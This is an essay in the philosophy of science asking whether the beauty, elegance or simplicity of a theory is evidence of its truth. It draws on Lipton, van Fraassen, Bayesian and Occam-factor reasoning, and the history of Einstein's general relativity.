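In *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), the philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation, which is the most probable given the evidence, from the loveliest, which would give us the most understanding if it were true. Opium very probably puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power", but that explanation gives us little understanding. A good conspiracy theory would explain a great deal if it were true, but it is probably false.

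Loveliness in this sense is close to elegance, since an elegant theory also accounts for a lot with a little, but it isn't quite the same as beauty. Lipton thought that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, and that this is often reasonable.

Lipton named one objection after Voltaire, whose novel *Candide* makes fun of a philosopher who insists that we live in the best of all possible worlds. Even if everybody agreed about which explanations were lovely, most of them might be false, because our world may be messy rather than the loveliest of all possible worlds. Part of his answer was that every method of reasoning beyond what we have observed faces a similar problem, as David Hume showed in the eighteenth century, since the world could always be one where the method fails.

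That is a fair reply to someone who doubts all induction, but it is less convincing to someone who trusts ordinary induction and doubts only the appeal to beauty. A lifetime of eating bread gives us evidence that it will keep nourishing us, but we have no comparable record of beautiful theories continuing to be true.

Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher, sees no need to connect a theory's beauty with its truth. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he holds that accepting a theory means believing only that it is right about what we can observe. He calls simplicity and explanatory power "pragmatic" virtues, which give us reasons to use a theory but not to believe it. A navigator, for example, may treat the stars as fixed to a great sphere around the Earth to make the calculations easier. According to Mohammadian's *Theoretical Virtues, Truth, and the Epistemic Aim of Scientific Theorizing* (2025),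 van Fraassen doesn't even consider more explanation desirable unless it makes a theory agree better with observation. He dismisses additions that explain more but predict nothing new as "philosophical playthings".

Van Fraassen's position is consistent, but it doesn't settle whether beautiful theories tend to predict well. Even someone who shares his doubts about unobservable things might want to know this, because two theories that fit every observation so far may make different predictions, and an engineer may have to rely on one of them.

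### Does a beautiful world need a beautiful theory?

McAllister thinks that answering Voltaire's objection by appealing to the beauty of nature confuses the properties of a theory with the properties of the things it describes. A true theory of snowflakes would have to describe their six-sided symmetry, but its equations could be very clumsy. Similarly, the gravitational field around a single point of mass is the same in every direction, like a sphere, but it is unclear what it would mean for a theory of gravity to be spherical.

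He adds that the argument is often circular. We can't see the symmetry between electricity and magnetism the way we can see a snowflake's. We believe in it because electric and magnetic fields play nearly interchangeable roles in Maxwell's equations, the nineteenth-century laws that describe them, so we can't use it as independent evidence for those equations.

McAllister goes too far, however, when he calls any similarity between the symmetries of a theory and those of the phenomena fortuitous. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether published a proof that, for a large class of theories, every continuous symmetry of the laws implies that some quantity is conserved. For instance, if the laws are the same at all times, then energy is conserved, which experimenters can check. But the evidence then comes from measurements of energy, and a physicist who has them doesn't need to appeal to beauty.

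### Learning from past success

The aesthetic induction, by which scientists come to admire the features of their successful theories, might connect beauty with success in a less mysterious way. McAllister defends it by adapting an argument that philosophers have used to defend induction in general:

1. Either some aesthetic features of theories go with empirical success, or none do.
2. If none do, no method will find any, and looking for them by induction is "neither beneficial nor detrimental".
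3. If some do, scientists will presumably propose a theory with those features one day, and its success will lead them to more theories like it, which will also succeed.
4. Induction is therefore at least as likely as any other method to find such features, and trying it costs nothing.

This shows at most that scientists would find a connection if there were one and they kept going long enough. McAllister himself sees "little evidence" that they have found one yet in any branch of science. If they had, he says, the benefits of choosing theories for their beauty would be much more obvious.

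It would also be easy to think that they had found one when they hadn't. Suppose that scientists pay attention to twenty features, that half of all theories have any given feature, and that none of the features has anything to do with success. The chance that a particular feature appears in all of the last five successful theories is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. If the features are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is:

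1 − (31/32)²⁰ ≈ 0.47

So nearly half the time, a field with five successes would show a perfect but meaningless pattern. McAllister accepts that something like this could happen. If there is no real connection, he expects scientists to keep adopting features that seem to work for a while and then dropping them.

Fu objects in *Beauty Leads to Truth* that the policy can do harm, and cites Hossenfelder's argument that aesthetic considerations have led physicists astray. This seems right, because acting on a pattern is riskier than looking for one. Writing down the colours worn by winning jockeys takes only a little time, but betting on those colours can lose a lot of money.

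How much harm scientists do by choosing the more beautiful theory to test depends on what they would otherwise have done. If two theories are equally good in other ways and there is time to test only one, choosing the more beautiful one is no worse than tossing a coin, even if beauty is no evidence of truth. But if they let beauty outweigh a better reason, such as the other theory being much cheaper to test, they choose worse. A taste shared by a whole community also does harm, because everyone then works on the same theory instead of dividing their efforts.

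If the induction did work, it would justify expecting a new theory with the right features to predict well. It would not directly show that the theory is true, because the community tracks theories' agreement with observation rather than their truth. Van Fraassen could accept the result and still decline to believe what the theory implies about things nobody can observe.

### Beauty as consistency

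Fu thinks McAllister is too pessimistic, because one feature, consistency, is connected with truth. A theory is inconsistent if it implies both a statement and its negation. Fu proposes reading "beauty leads to truth" as "ugliness leads to falsehood", or more exactly as "inconsistent theories cannot be true".

The main example is Dirac's dislike of quantum electrodynamics (QED), the quantum theory of light and charged particles. In 1950 Dirac told the physicist Freeman Dyson that he might have thought the new ideas correct "if they had not been so ugly". Calculations in the theory gave infinite values for quantities such as mass and charge, and physicists replaced these with finite values, a procedure called renormalization. Dirac complained that in sensible mathematics one neglects a quantity when it is small, not because it is infinitely large and unwelcome. Richard Feynman, who helped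 to develop the procedure, called it "hocus-pocus" and pointed out that nobody had proved the theory consistent. So Dirac's sense of ugliness may well have been a suspicion that the mathematics was inconsistent.

Fu finds it surprisingly hard to justify the claim that a contradiction can't be true, which most people would think obvious. The usual argument is that anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a theory implies both that an atom gives off energy and that it doesn't. If the atom gives off energy, then either it gives off energy or the moon is made of cheese. But the theory also implies that the atom doesn't give off energy, so the moon must be made of cheese. We could derive any other claim the same way, which makes the theory useless.

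However, physicists have used inconsistent theories without drawing such conclusions. Niels Bohr's early model of the atom treated energy as continuous for some purposes and as coming in separate steps for others, yet it made successful predictions. Logicians have also developed paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement.

Fu therefore appeals to history. Inconsistent theories have been less successful than the consistent ones that replaced them, as Bohr's model was less successful than quantum mechanics, so we can expect the pattern to continue. This is rather weak evidence, because the replacements came later, when physicists had more data and better mathematics, and we would expect them to do better anyway. It seems more natural to say that a contradiction can't be true because of what the word "not" means. Fu considers a similar reply but objects that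 it doesn't explain how physicists actually come to reject theories, which is a separate question.

Whatever the justification, the principle rules out very little. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Following Weinberg, Fu points out that we could change the exponent from 2 to 2.01 without creating a contradiction. The same is true of 2.001, 2.0001, and so on, so infinitely many laws of this form are consistent, and we can choose between them only by observation.

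Relativity is less flexible, because the same change would conflict with its assumptions. Physicists call such a theory rigid and tend to find it beautiful. Fu treats rigidity as a high degree of consistency, but explicitly does not claim that rigid theories are more likely to be true than other consistent ones.

It also isn't clear that beauty plays any role here, since a physicist with no aesthetic sense would still reject a theory on finding a contradiction in it. Fu conjectures in response that scientists feel distaste, and distrust the theory, only when its content clashes with its mathematical framework, and not when someone has deliberately built the framework to contain contradictions. Fu accepts that this conjecture needs more evidence.

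Peebles (2024) reports in *The Physicists' Philosophy of Physics* that the predicted and measured values of the electron's magnetism now agree to about one part in a trillion. The prediction comes from the Standard Model, which includes QED. Physicists regard QED as an approximation to something deeper, so Dirac was right that it wasn't the final word. But anyone who expected it to predict badly because it was ugly would have been wrong.

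### Feelings of fit

A scientist may sense that something is wrong with a theory before being able to say what. Miyata-Sturm uses this to explain how beauty might be a sign of truth. While we think, our minds keep track of how well the thinking is going, mostly without our noticing, which psychologists call metacognition. We usually learn the result through a feeling. When a word is on the tip of our tongue, for instance, we feel that we probably know it and should keep trying.

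Scientists working with a theory derive predictions from it, try out small changes and compare it with everything else they know. Miyata-Sturm suggests that the mind also runs these checks in the background, and that we experience the results as aesthetic feelings. The theory feels elegant if everything goes smoothly and messy if something doesn't fit. Elegance would then be a fallible sign that the theory agrees with what the scientist already knows, and that nobody has patched it to escape awkward evidence or fitted it to random errors in the data.

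This account links beauty to truth indirectly, and the link depends on how reliable the monitoring is. Miyata-Sturm cites a 2016 study of mental arithmetic by Fernandez Cruz, Arango-Muñoz and Volz, in which people reported whether they felt they had made a mistake. Their feeling was correct in almost 90% of trials. In a study of perceptual tasks, Boldt and colleagues found that the more confident people were, the fewer mistakes they made.

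The 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people got the sums wrong. If they made mistakes in one trial out of ten, someone who never felt an error would also have been right 90% of the time. In the study, feelings of error did go together with actual errors, so they carried some information, but we can't tell how much from the 90% figure alone.

A bigger problem is that arithmetic is a very favourable case. Miyata-Sturm explains that metacognition works because we learn which cues have accompanied success in the past. By adulthood, most people have done thousands of sums and found out whether they were right, whereas a physicist might see experiments confirm or refute only a few fundamental theories in a career.

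The feeling also depends on what the scientist has in mind. If they consider a theory apart from the evidence, Miyata-Sturm says, the feeling indicates only that its parts fit together. Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, felt this way about a rival theory, that the Earth is contracting. After arguing that it was false, he admitted that it still had "a degree of attractiveness". In fundamental physics, there is often no evidence yet that could weaken the feeling. Miyata-Sturm concedes in a note that the connection with evidence is less relevant to theoretical physics, but people appeal to beauty most often in that field.

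A claim can also feel true for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate their confidence in 60 plausible statements, on a scale from 1 to 7, on each of three occasions two weeks apart. Average confidence in the 20 statements that appeared every time, some true and some false, rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while confidence in the statements students saw only once stayed about the same. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and usually explain it by saying that repetition makes a statement easier to take in and that people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

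Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues created a similar illusion using sudden insight. In *The Dark Side of Eureka* (2020), they gave 300 people factual claims that each contained a scrambled word, such as "ithlium" for "lithium". People rated claims as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the claim was false. The effect was strongest when they reported an "Aha!" moment, at about 0.63 standard deviations, which is medium-sized by psychologists' standards.

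The team later tried this with broader beliefs, such as that people's core qualities are fixed. In an experiment with 3,000 people, those who solved an anagram and had an "Aha!" moment again rated the beliefs as truer. In a further experiment, with 1,564 people, this happened only when the insight came at the same moment as the belief. Unscrambling a word provides no evidence about human nature, so people apparently mistook the feeling they got from the puzzle for a sign that the belief was true.

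In these experiments, people quickly rated claims that most of them had little reason to care about. A physicist who spends years on a theory has time to correct a first impression. But those years could also make the physicist's judgment worse, because a theory becomes easier to work with as one gets used to it, whether or not it is true. The physicist might mistake that ease for a sign that the theory is true.

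Currie argues that scientific training teaches people to take aesthetic pleasure in what helps them find things out, so the training is what justifies relying on that pleasure. This suggests that a geologist whose guesses about rock layers have often been corrected by further digging has reason to trust a feeling that the layers fit together, while a theorist who has learned mainly from other theorists' enthusiasm for an untested idea has much less reason to trust a similar feeling.

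Some philosophers doubt that scientists who call a theory beautiful are really talking about beauty. Cain Todd, for example, suspects that they often just mean the theory seems to explain things well. If so, calling it beautiful adds no further reason to believe it. Ivanova describes a brain-imaging study by Semir Zeki and colleagues in which mathematicians looked at equations they had earlier called beautiful. This activated an area of the brain that also responds to beautiful paintings and music. The mathematicians' pleasure therefore seems genuine, but the study doesn't show whether it is evidence of anything.

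### A mind and a mathematics suited to the world

Perhaps we can trust our sense of beauty in theories because it evolved in the world they describe. Our ancestors survived partly by noticing patterns, and natural selection may have left us with a liking for the kinds of pattern found in nature. Peebles, a cosmologist, makes a related point when he asks how the fittest could survive if what it takes to be fit kept changing. He offers this as everyday evidence that nature follows rules we can discover. It doesn't follow that we would find those rules beautiful, especially rules for things our ancestors never dealt with.

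Electrons, for example, can behave as if they were in two places at once, like the photon at the half-silvered mirror. Peebles points out that this goes against normal logic and concludes that "We must adjust our logic of how the world operates". If evolution did not prepare our logic for electrons, it seems unlikely that it prepared our taste in theories about them.

Peebles justifies theories by successful predictions that their inventors had not considered when they built them, rather than by taste. He writes that people are so good at inventing stories to fit the facts that a theory which agrees with many known observations "might be only a clever contrivance". He also warns that theorists can often improve the fit by adjusting a theory's parameters, so the important tests are predictions that, if wrong, no adjustment could fix.

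The philosopher Mark Steiner made a more specific case, which Fu summarizes. Mathematicians choose concepts partly because they lead to beautiful theorems. Physicists then guess at new laws by analogy with existing mathematics, sometimes before they know what the guess would mean physically. On Steiner's account, Schrödinger found his equation by supposing that the mechanics of tiny particles resembled the mathematics of light waves, and the physical picture came from interpreting the equation afterwards. If people chose the mathematics for its beauty, it is surprising that it describes atoms. Steiner took such successes to suggest that the universe is in some way friendly to human minds.

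Another philosopher, Sorin Bangu, argues that the founders of quantum theory had little else to guide them. Their usual ways of constructing theories didn't carry over to atoms, and experiments were often at an impasse. According to Bangu, Dirac's method of perfecting the mathematics and hoping that the physics would follow succeeded more often than not. To check this, we would need to know about all the beautiful guesses that failed, many of which physicists probably never published. Mathematics also fits physics partly because people such as Newton developed some of it in order to do physics.

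Even if Steiner is right, false theories can be written in the same beautiful mathematics as true ones. A physicist can use it to write down a hundred different equations for the electron, nearly all of which will be wrong. Steiner's argument therefore gives us good reason to look for new laws among the structures that mathematicians admire (the discovery claim), but much less reason to believe any particular law found there.

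### Beauty as a sign of understanding

Ivanova thinks the link between beauty and truth is hard to justify, and explores whether beauty is instead a sign of understanding. On this view, understanding something means grasping how the facts about it fit together. A student who can recite Newton's laws but can't apply them to a pendulum lacks this understanding. Poincaré held that we experience beauty when we see how apparently unconnected phenomena belong together, and that such understanding, more than truth, is the aim of science. Angela Breitenbach, drawing on Kant, similarly argues that judgements of beauty are about our own reflection on the world rather than features of the world. On this view, simple and unified theories please us because they help us understand.

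Linking a theory's beauty to the understanding it gives explains why a false theory can be beautiful. Newton's theory of gravity unites falling apples, tides and the orbits of the planets, and anyone who sees how it does so has understood something, even though the theory isn't exactly true. The link also explains why scientists keep wanting simplicity and unity even when their most successful theories lack them.

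Miyata-Sturm objects that understanding can replace truth only if it is possible without truth, and that even philosophers who think it is tend to make truth a requirement again. Angela Potochnik, for example, says that we may accept an idea when its "divergence from truth is insignificant", and Catherine Elgin says that its departures from the truth must be negligible. If understanding requires a theory to be nearly true, then a sign of understanding is also a sign of near-truth, and we still have to explain why beauty would be one.

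The objection works well against those two accounts but has less force against Henk de Regt's, which Ivanova also discusses. De Regt points out that if understanding required truth, past scientists with successful but false theories would have understood nothing. He takes understanding to be the ability to use a theory within a certain domain, which an engineer can do with Newton's theory whether or not it is true. But on that account, finding a theory beautiful tells us only that we can use it, which van Fraassen would have granted. People can also feel that they understand when they don't.

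The idea may matter more in subjects where experiments can't settle much. *The Beauty of Understanding* (Bryson, 2017) argues that philosophers already rely on beauty when they judge one philosophical theory to be simpler or more coherent than another. Like judgements of beauty, these judgements aren't based on a set of principles, but they aren't arbitrary either. Bryson concludes that beauty is part of what makes a philosophical theory better. Even if he is right about how philosophers judge theories, Voltaire's objection still applies, and philosophers have fewer ways than physicists to find out that a beautiful theory is false.

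### Virtues as the aim of science

Mohammadian proposes that scientific theorizing aims to produce theories with as many virtues as possible, each to as high a degree as possible. These virtues include Kuhn's five criteria and others such as predictive power, explanatory power and unification. If simplicity is part of the aim, scientists are entitled to seek it without first showing that it leads to truth. The philosopher Carl Hempel had put a similar idea to Kuhn, who agreed in 1983 that it improved on his own account, in which science aims to solve puzzles.

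The proposal has some appeal, because scientists can't be after truth alone. Mohammadian borrows an example in which geologists count, measure and classify billions of grains of sand on a beach. They would learn a huge number of truths, but most of us would think they had wasted their time. But wanting a theory to be simple is not a reason to think it is true. Someone can reasonably want a house to be both beautiful and sound without taking its beauty as evidence that it is sound.

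Mohammadian does argue that an impressive balance of virtues is connected with truth, using the electron microscope as his example. On the version of scientific realism he considers, we are justified in believing in a property of the electron once we can detect that property. To build a scanning electron microscope, which fires a narrow beam of electrons at a sample and collects what comes off, engineers needed a theory of electrons accurate enough to aim the beam to within nanometres and broad enough to cover how electrons interact with lenses, samples and detectors. The theory also had to be consistent, both internally and with the other theories behind the machine. It had to predict the signals the sample would give off, and be fruitful enough to help the engineers solve problems along the way. He concludes that an impressive balance of virtues is necessary for detection, but not sufficient,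 because somebody also has to do the experiment.

However, he does not list simplicity and unification among the virtues that the microscope required. To support these two, he points to realists who already hold that such virtues are evidence of truth, which is the point in dispute. The example is consistent with engineers building the same microscope using an ugly theory of electrons, provided that the theory was accurate, consistent and broad enough.

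## How much elegance should raise a theory's probability

Suppose true theories strike scientists as beautiful more often than false ones, for whatever reason. Someone who learns that physicists find a new theory beautiful should then become more confident in it. How much more depends on how confident they were before and how strongly beauty correlates with truth.

Bayes' rule combines the two. A person's credence in a claim is their degree of belief in it, as a number between 0 and 1. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, where a credence of 0.75 becomes odds of 3 to 1:

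odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Here the observation is that the scientific community finds the theory beautiful. The historical record gives only a rough idea of how often this happens with true and false theories, so suppose that the community finds 80% of true theories beautiful and 5% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 80/5, or 16.

A ratio of 16 would be respectable evidence. *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) uses the example of a coin that may have two heads. Four heads in a row would favour a two-headed coin over a fair one by the same ratio, because a two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin has only a 1 in 16 chance of landing heads four times in a row.

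Now suppose that there are 1,000 equally probable candidates, one of which is true. The odds on any one of them are 1 to 999. If the community finds a particular candidate beautiful, its odds rise to 16 to 999, so our credence in it goes from 0.1% to about 1.6%. It stays this low because about 50 of the 999 false theories will also be beautiful, so even if the true theory is beautiful, it is only one of about 51 beautiful theories.

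If there are only two candidates, an equally reliable judgement of beauty raises the odds from 1:1 to 16:1, and our credence from 50% to about 94%. To reach 95% when starting from 1 in 1,000, we would need a likelihood ratio of 19 × 999, or about 19,000. Even if the community found every true theory beautiful, it would have to find only one false theory in 19,000 beautiful. So elegance can settle the choice between theories only where evidence has already ruled out most of the rivals.

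The 94% figure also does not take into account what the community thinks of the other theory. If that one is beautiful too, the probability goes back to 50%. The figure also assumes that one of the two theories is true. If there is an even chance that the truth is something nobody has thought of, our credence in the beautiful theory starts at 25% and rises only to about 84%. Philosophers disagree about whether a long failure to find rivals makes such an unknown alternative less likely.

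Theorists also discard many ugly ideas before anyone else sees them, which makes beauty weaker evidence among the theories that remain. Suppose they publish every theory they find beautiful but only a tenth of the ugly ones. About 98% of the true published theories and 34% of the false ones will then be beautiful, and the likelihood ratio falls from 16 to less than 3. If they published only beautiful theories, beauty would not help a reader choose between them.

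### Simplicity and prediction

We can only guess at the likelihood ratio for most kinds of beauty, but statisticians can show that simplicity helps under certain conditions.

Jefferys and Berger illustrate one reason with an experiment of 1608, in which Galileo released a ball at various heights on a slope and measured how far it flew after leaving the slope. A quadratic equation fits the seven distances in his notebook well. An equation with powers up to the sixth fits them perfectly, but an equation of that kind can pass through any seven such points. The sixth-power equation also makes implausible predictions for balls released from greater heights. Galileo's measurements contained small errors, and the more complicated equation fits those errors too, which statisticians call overfitting.

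The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to correct for it. The log-likelihood of a theory is the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the data, once we have adjusted its parameters to fit as well as possible. A number closer to zero means a better fit (at least when the outcomes are discrete). But because we adjusted the parameters to these data, the theory will usually do worse on new data. Akaike showed that, with enough data and under some technical assumptions, the fit is too flattering by about one unit per parameter on average. So he subtracted the number of parameters:

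score = log-likelihood − number of parameters

For example, suppose that one theory has 2 parameters and a log-likelihood of −52, while another has 8 parameters and fits better, at −48:

simpler theory: −52 − 2 = −54

more complex theory: −48 − 8 = −56

The simpler theory has the higher score, so we should expect it to predict new data of the same kind slightly better. But if we had ten times as many measurements and the complex theory kept the same advantage on each, the simpler theory would score −522 and the complex one −488, a clear lead for the complex theory. This is because the reward for simplicity stays the same as data accumulate, while any real advantage in fit keeps growing.

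The score measures how well a theory predicts, not whether it is true. A false but simple theory can predict better than a true one with many parameters if there is too little data to estimate all those parameters accurately.

Miyata-Sturm thinks that a sense of elegance can protect scientists from something like overfitting even when they have no curve to fit. When geologists first explained the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor, some observations seemed to contradict their explanation, such as old rocks near the ridges, where the sea floor should have been new. Harry Hess, who had proposed that the sea floor spreads, said that if one disregarded these observations "everything fits just as it should". He was right, and the observations turned out to be misleading. But advocates of a false theory can also disregard awkward observations, and their theory will then feel just as elegant. Akaike's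 method is safer because it keeps all the data and penalizes the theory for its complexity.

### The Occam factor

Simple theories also tend to make more precise predictions, and a precise prediction that comes true deserves more credit than a vague one.

Suppose one theory predicts that a quantity lies between 0.50 and 0.51, with every value in that range equally likely. A rival theory has an adjustable parameter and could produce any value from 0 to 1 with equal probability. A measurement of 0.503 favours the precise theory by 100 to 1, because that theory concentrates its probability in a range a hundredth as wide. It can do this only by ruling out every value outside that range, so a measurement of 0.62 would refute it.

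The physicist David MacKay calls the penalty on the flexible theory an Occam factor. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam’s Razor*, asks what comes next in the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. Most people would add 4 each time and answer 15. But we could also get each number from the previous one, *x*, by calculating

−*x*³/11 + 9*x*²/11 + 23/11

which fits the four numbers just as well and makes the next one about −19.9. MacKay gives the two kinds of rule equal credence at the start. He then assumes that the starting number and the number to be added could each be any integer from −50 to 50, and that each coefficient in the cubic rule could be any fraction with a numerator in the same range and a denominator from 1 to 50. Only a tiny proportion of the possible cubic rules produce this sequence, so the data favour addition by about forty million to one.

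MacKay gets this result without assuming that simple rules are more likely to be true. He says that anyone can also favour the simpler theory in advance "on aesthetic grounds", but that this isn't necessary.

The figure of forty million depends on the ranges, however. If we allowed numerators only from −25 to 25 and denominators only up to 11, the ratio would be about 1.7 million. That still strongly favors addition, but the choice of ranges matters more in less extreme cases. In the first example, if the rival's range were only 0.1 wide and included the measured value, the advantage would be 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1.

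Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and in 1915 astronomers could not explain about 45 seconds of arc per century of this motion, give or take 5. (A second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree.) General relativity predicted 43, as Janssen and Renn (2021) recount in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*. A slight change to the exponent in Newton's law of gravity could also have accounted for the motion, because such changes can produce almost any shift. If we treat the 5 seconds as a standard deviation and suppose that the adjusted theory could equally well have given any value from 0 to 100, the observation favours Einstein by about 7 to 1. If it could have given anything from −100 to 100, the ratio is about 15 to 1, and Newton's theory gives no basis for choosing the range.

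Profumo (2026), in *What Naturalness Measures*, objects that this defence of simplicity rests on an "ungrounded" choice of range. MacKay accepts that the numbers depend on subjective assumptions, but argues that no one can make inferences without assumptions, and that a theory with more freedom gets some penalty whichever range we choose. This is a good reason to trust the direction of the effect, at least when the extra freedom spreads out the predictions, but a much weaker reason to trust its size.

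The problem is worse for fine-tuning, which physicists also quantify. In the earlier example, where *p* = *q* − *r*, the theory looked badly tuned because a tiny change in *q* could double *p*. But we could describe the same theory using *p* and *r* as the basic parameters and calculate *q* from them. Then *p* is itself a basic parameter, so a tiny change in a parameter can no longer double it, and the tuning disappears. Profumo argues that only the general form of the relation between parameters and observations is objective, and that the tuning number depends on how we choose to describe the theory. A physicist may have good reasons to think *q* and *r* are more fundamental than *p*, but those reasons have to come from physics rather than from the tuning number.

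Akaike's correction and the Occam factor both need data. A theory of quantum gravity that nobody can test gets no credit for a successful prediction, however few parameters it has. If we want to favour it before any test, we have to give it a higher initial credence.

### Favouring short descriptions

Jefferys and Berger describe a 1921 proposal by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys to sort possible laws by their number of adjustable parameters and give those with fewer a higher initial probability. Jeffreys later doubted that anyone would ever make this rule precise enough to cover all laws. He wrote that a complete version would represent what a perfect reasoner knew on arriving in the world, before observing anything.

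The mathematician Ray Solomonoff came closer in the 1960s. His method treats each theory as a computer program that generates its predictions, and halves the program's initial weight for each extra bit (0 or 1) in its length. A theory whose program is 10 bits longer than its rival's therefore starts out about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times less probable.

There is a simple argument that something like this is unavoidable. If theories exclude one another, at most 100 can have a probability of 1% or more, and at most 1,000 can have 0.1% or more. There are infinitely many possible theories, but only finitely many have descriptions shorter than any given length. So if we go through them from shortest to longest, their probabilities must eventually shrink towards zero.

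The argument shows only that probability must eventually fall as theories get longer, not that a one-line theory is more probable than a two-line one. We could give every theory shorter than a thousand pages almost no probability, start favouring brevity only after that, and the probabilities would still add up to 1. So the argument rules out giving all theories the same probability, but it allows almost any probabilities for the few that physicists are actually comparing.

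The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. The equation of general relativity fits on a mug if the reader already knows the notation for curved spaces, but explaining it to someone who knows only arithmetic would take many pages. Solomonoff's defenders point out that a program of fixed length can translate between any two general-purpose programming languages, so a theory's shortest descriptions in the two languages can't differ by more than the length of the translator. But even a 100-bit translator could change a theory's initial probability by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Enough data would outweigh this difference, but people appeal to beauty mainly when they don't have enough data.

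Physicists also invent short notation for whatever they use often, so a theory may be short in their notation because it resembles earlier successful theories. In that case, its brevity is no more reliable as evidence than a taste for elegance learned from those same theories.

Perhaps we could instead learn which theories to favour by studying equations that already work. Constantin, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Patterns in the Equations of Physics*, counted the symbols in four collections of formulas:

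- 852 from a handbook covering nearly all of physics
- 100 from Richard Feynman's lectures
- 78 from a Wikipedia list of equations named after people
- 71 proposed formulas for the energy of the inflaton, a field that may have driven a very rapid expansion of the early universe

In each collection, the researchers ranked the symbols from most common to rarest. Variables, constants, multiplication and division were at or near the top, while sines and logarithms were rare. In the first three collections, the frequency fell by about 28% from each rank to the next. Formulas they generated at random, with the same range of lengths as Feynman's, did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest using the pattern to assign initial probabilities when a computer searches for a formula to fit data.

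This seems a sensible way to save computing time. It is less clear whether the pattern tells us anything about nature, because it might reflect how physicists like to write. Some of it comes from the need to match units, since we can multiply a mass by a speed but cannot take the logarithm of a mass. Constantin and colleagues propose a test in which a computer evolves formulas, selecting them only for how well they fit physical data, to see whether the same pattern appears. They report that preliminary experiments support the idea that the pattern reflects nature as well as physicists' habits.

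Even so, the results would not help much with the theories that physicists call beautiful. The researchers left out every law that contains derivatives or integrals, which excludes the usual forms of Maxwell's equations, Schrödinger's equation and general relativity. The 71 inflaton formulas are rival descriptions of the same thing, so nearly all of them must be false, yet they follow much the same pattern, with a fall of about 22% per rank. The pattern can therefore help to separate formulas a physicist might propose from random strings of symbols, but so far it has not been much use in telling which proposals are true.

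### Einstein and the eclipse

General relativity predicts that the sun bends passing starlight about twice as much as Newton's theory implies. British expeditions measured the bending during the eclipse of May 1919. In a well-known story, someone asked Einstein what he would have done if the results had contradicted his theory, and he answered, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord. The theory is correct."

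There are reasons to doubt this story. According to Hentschel (2005), in *Testing Relativity*, it comes from Ilse Rosenthal-Schneider, who was a student in Berlin at the time and wrote it down in 1957. On her own account, Einstein had already received a telegram with the first results, so he already knew something about the outcome. She also named the wrong sender, as the telegram came from the physicist Hendrik Lorentz. *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity* (2019) quotes its tentative value for the shift as "between nine-tenths of a second and twice that". This was good news but not conclusive, because Einstein's prediction was near the top of the range and the Newtonian one was near the bottom. That December, Einstein told the astronomer Arthur Eddington that the whole theory would have to be abandoned if another effect it predicted, the reddening of light by gravity, did not exist.

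Einstein's strong confidence a few years earlier is better documented. In March 1914, he wrote to a friend that the "harmony" of the relationships within his theory left him without "the slightest doubt about its correctness". That year he also told his friend Michele Besso that he no longer doubted the system, "whether the observation of the solar eclipse succeeds or not" (quoted in AIP's *Einstein's portrait*).

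But Einstein was praising an earlier version of the theory, which he abandoned in the autumn of 1915. That version predicted half as much bending of light as general relativity does. The astronomer Erwin Freundlich went to Russia to measure the bending at an eclipse in August 1914, but the outbreak of the First World War stopped him. An accurate measurement would have counted against the theory that Einstein had stopped doubting. *Einstein's Attitude Towards Experiments* (Hentschel, 1992) shows that he had been more cautious in 1913. He told Freundlich that year that only the eclipse could decide between his theory and that of the physicist Gunnar Nordström, because "Nothing can be done here through theoretical means".

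The early version also did badly on Mercury. In June 1913, Einstein and Besso worked out that it accounted for only 18 of the 43 unexplained seconds of arc. Janssen and Renn report that Einstein kept quiet about this and carried on. When the final theory gave the full 43 in November 1915, he was so excited, he later said, that he had heart palpitations. So by 1919 the Mercury result gave him a much better reason for confidence than the theory's harmony did.

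In *Einstein's Arrogance*, the rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argues that Einstein's confidence in general relativity was more reasonable than it sounds. Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. If there are 100 million possible theories, we need about 27 bits to give the right one a probability above 50%, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A test that only one false theory in a million can pass would still leave about 100 false theories. So by the time Einstein wrote down the right equations, he must already have had enough evidence to pick them out from a vast number of alternatives. Yudkowsky thinks it would be an odd coincidence if Einstein had just enough evidence to notice the theory and no more. He concludes that Einstein probably had far more than enough, and could be confident before the eclipse.

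On this scale, a sense of beauty with a likelihood ratio of 16 provides 4 bits, and the other 23 would have to come from elsewhere. Einstein did have other evidence. Yudkowsky mentions in a later essay, *Einstein's Speed*, that any new theory had to fit special relativity and the conservation of energy and momentum, and had to explain why a body's resistance to being pushed is always proportional to its weight. Experiments had confirmed this proportionality to within a few parts in a hundred million. These constraints ruled out a great many theories before the eclipse observations.

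Yudkowsky is surely right that finding a correct theory in a huge space of possibilities takes either a lot of evidence or a lot of luck, but luck is hard to rule out. In a comment on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson points out that most theorists who think they have the right theory are wrong, and that Einstein "could have been a lucky draw from the same process". If evidence had narrowed the field to 100 theories and 100 confident physicists had each chosen a different one, one of them would have been right, and we would now credit that physicist with remarkable insight.

 

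The argument from coincidence also has a gap, because a theorist who is eliminating candidates usually stops when one is left, and may then have only slightly more evidence than it took to eliminate the others. Einstein's history suggests caution too. In 1914 he had most of the same constraints and felt just as sure, but his equations were wrong. Unlike his certainty, the calculation for Mercury distinguished the false theory from the true one.

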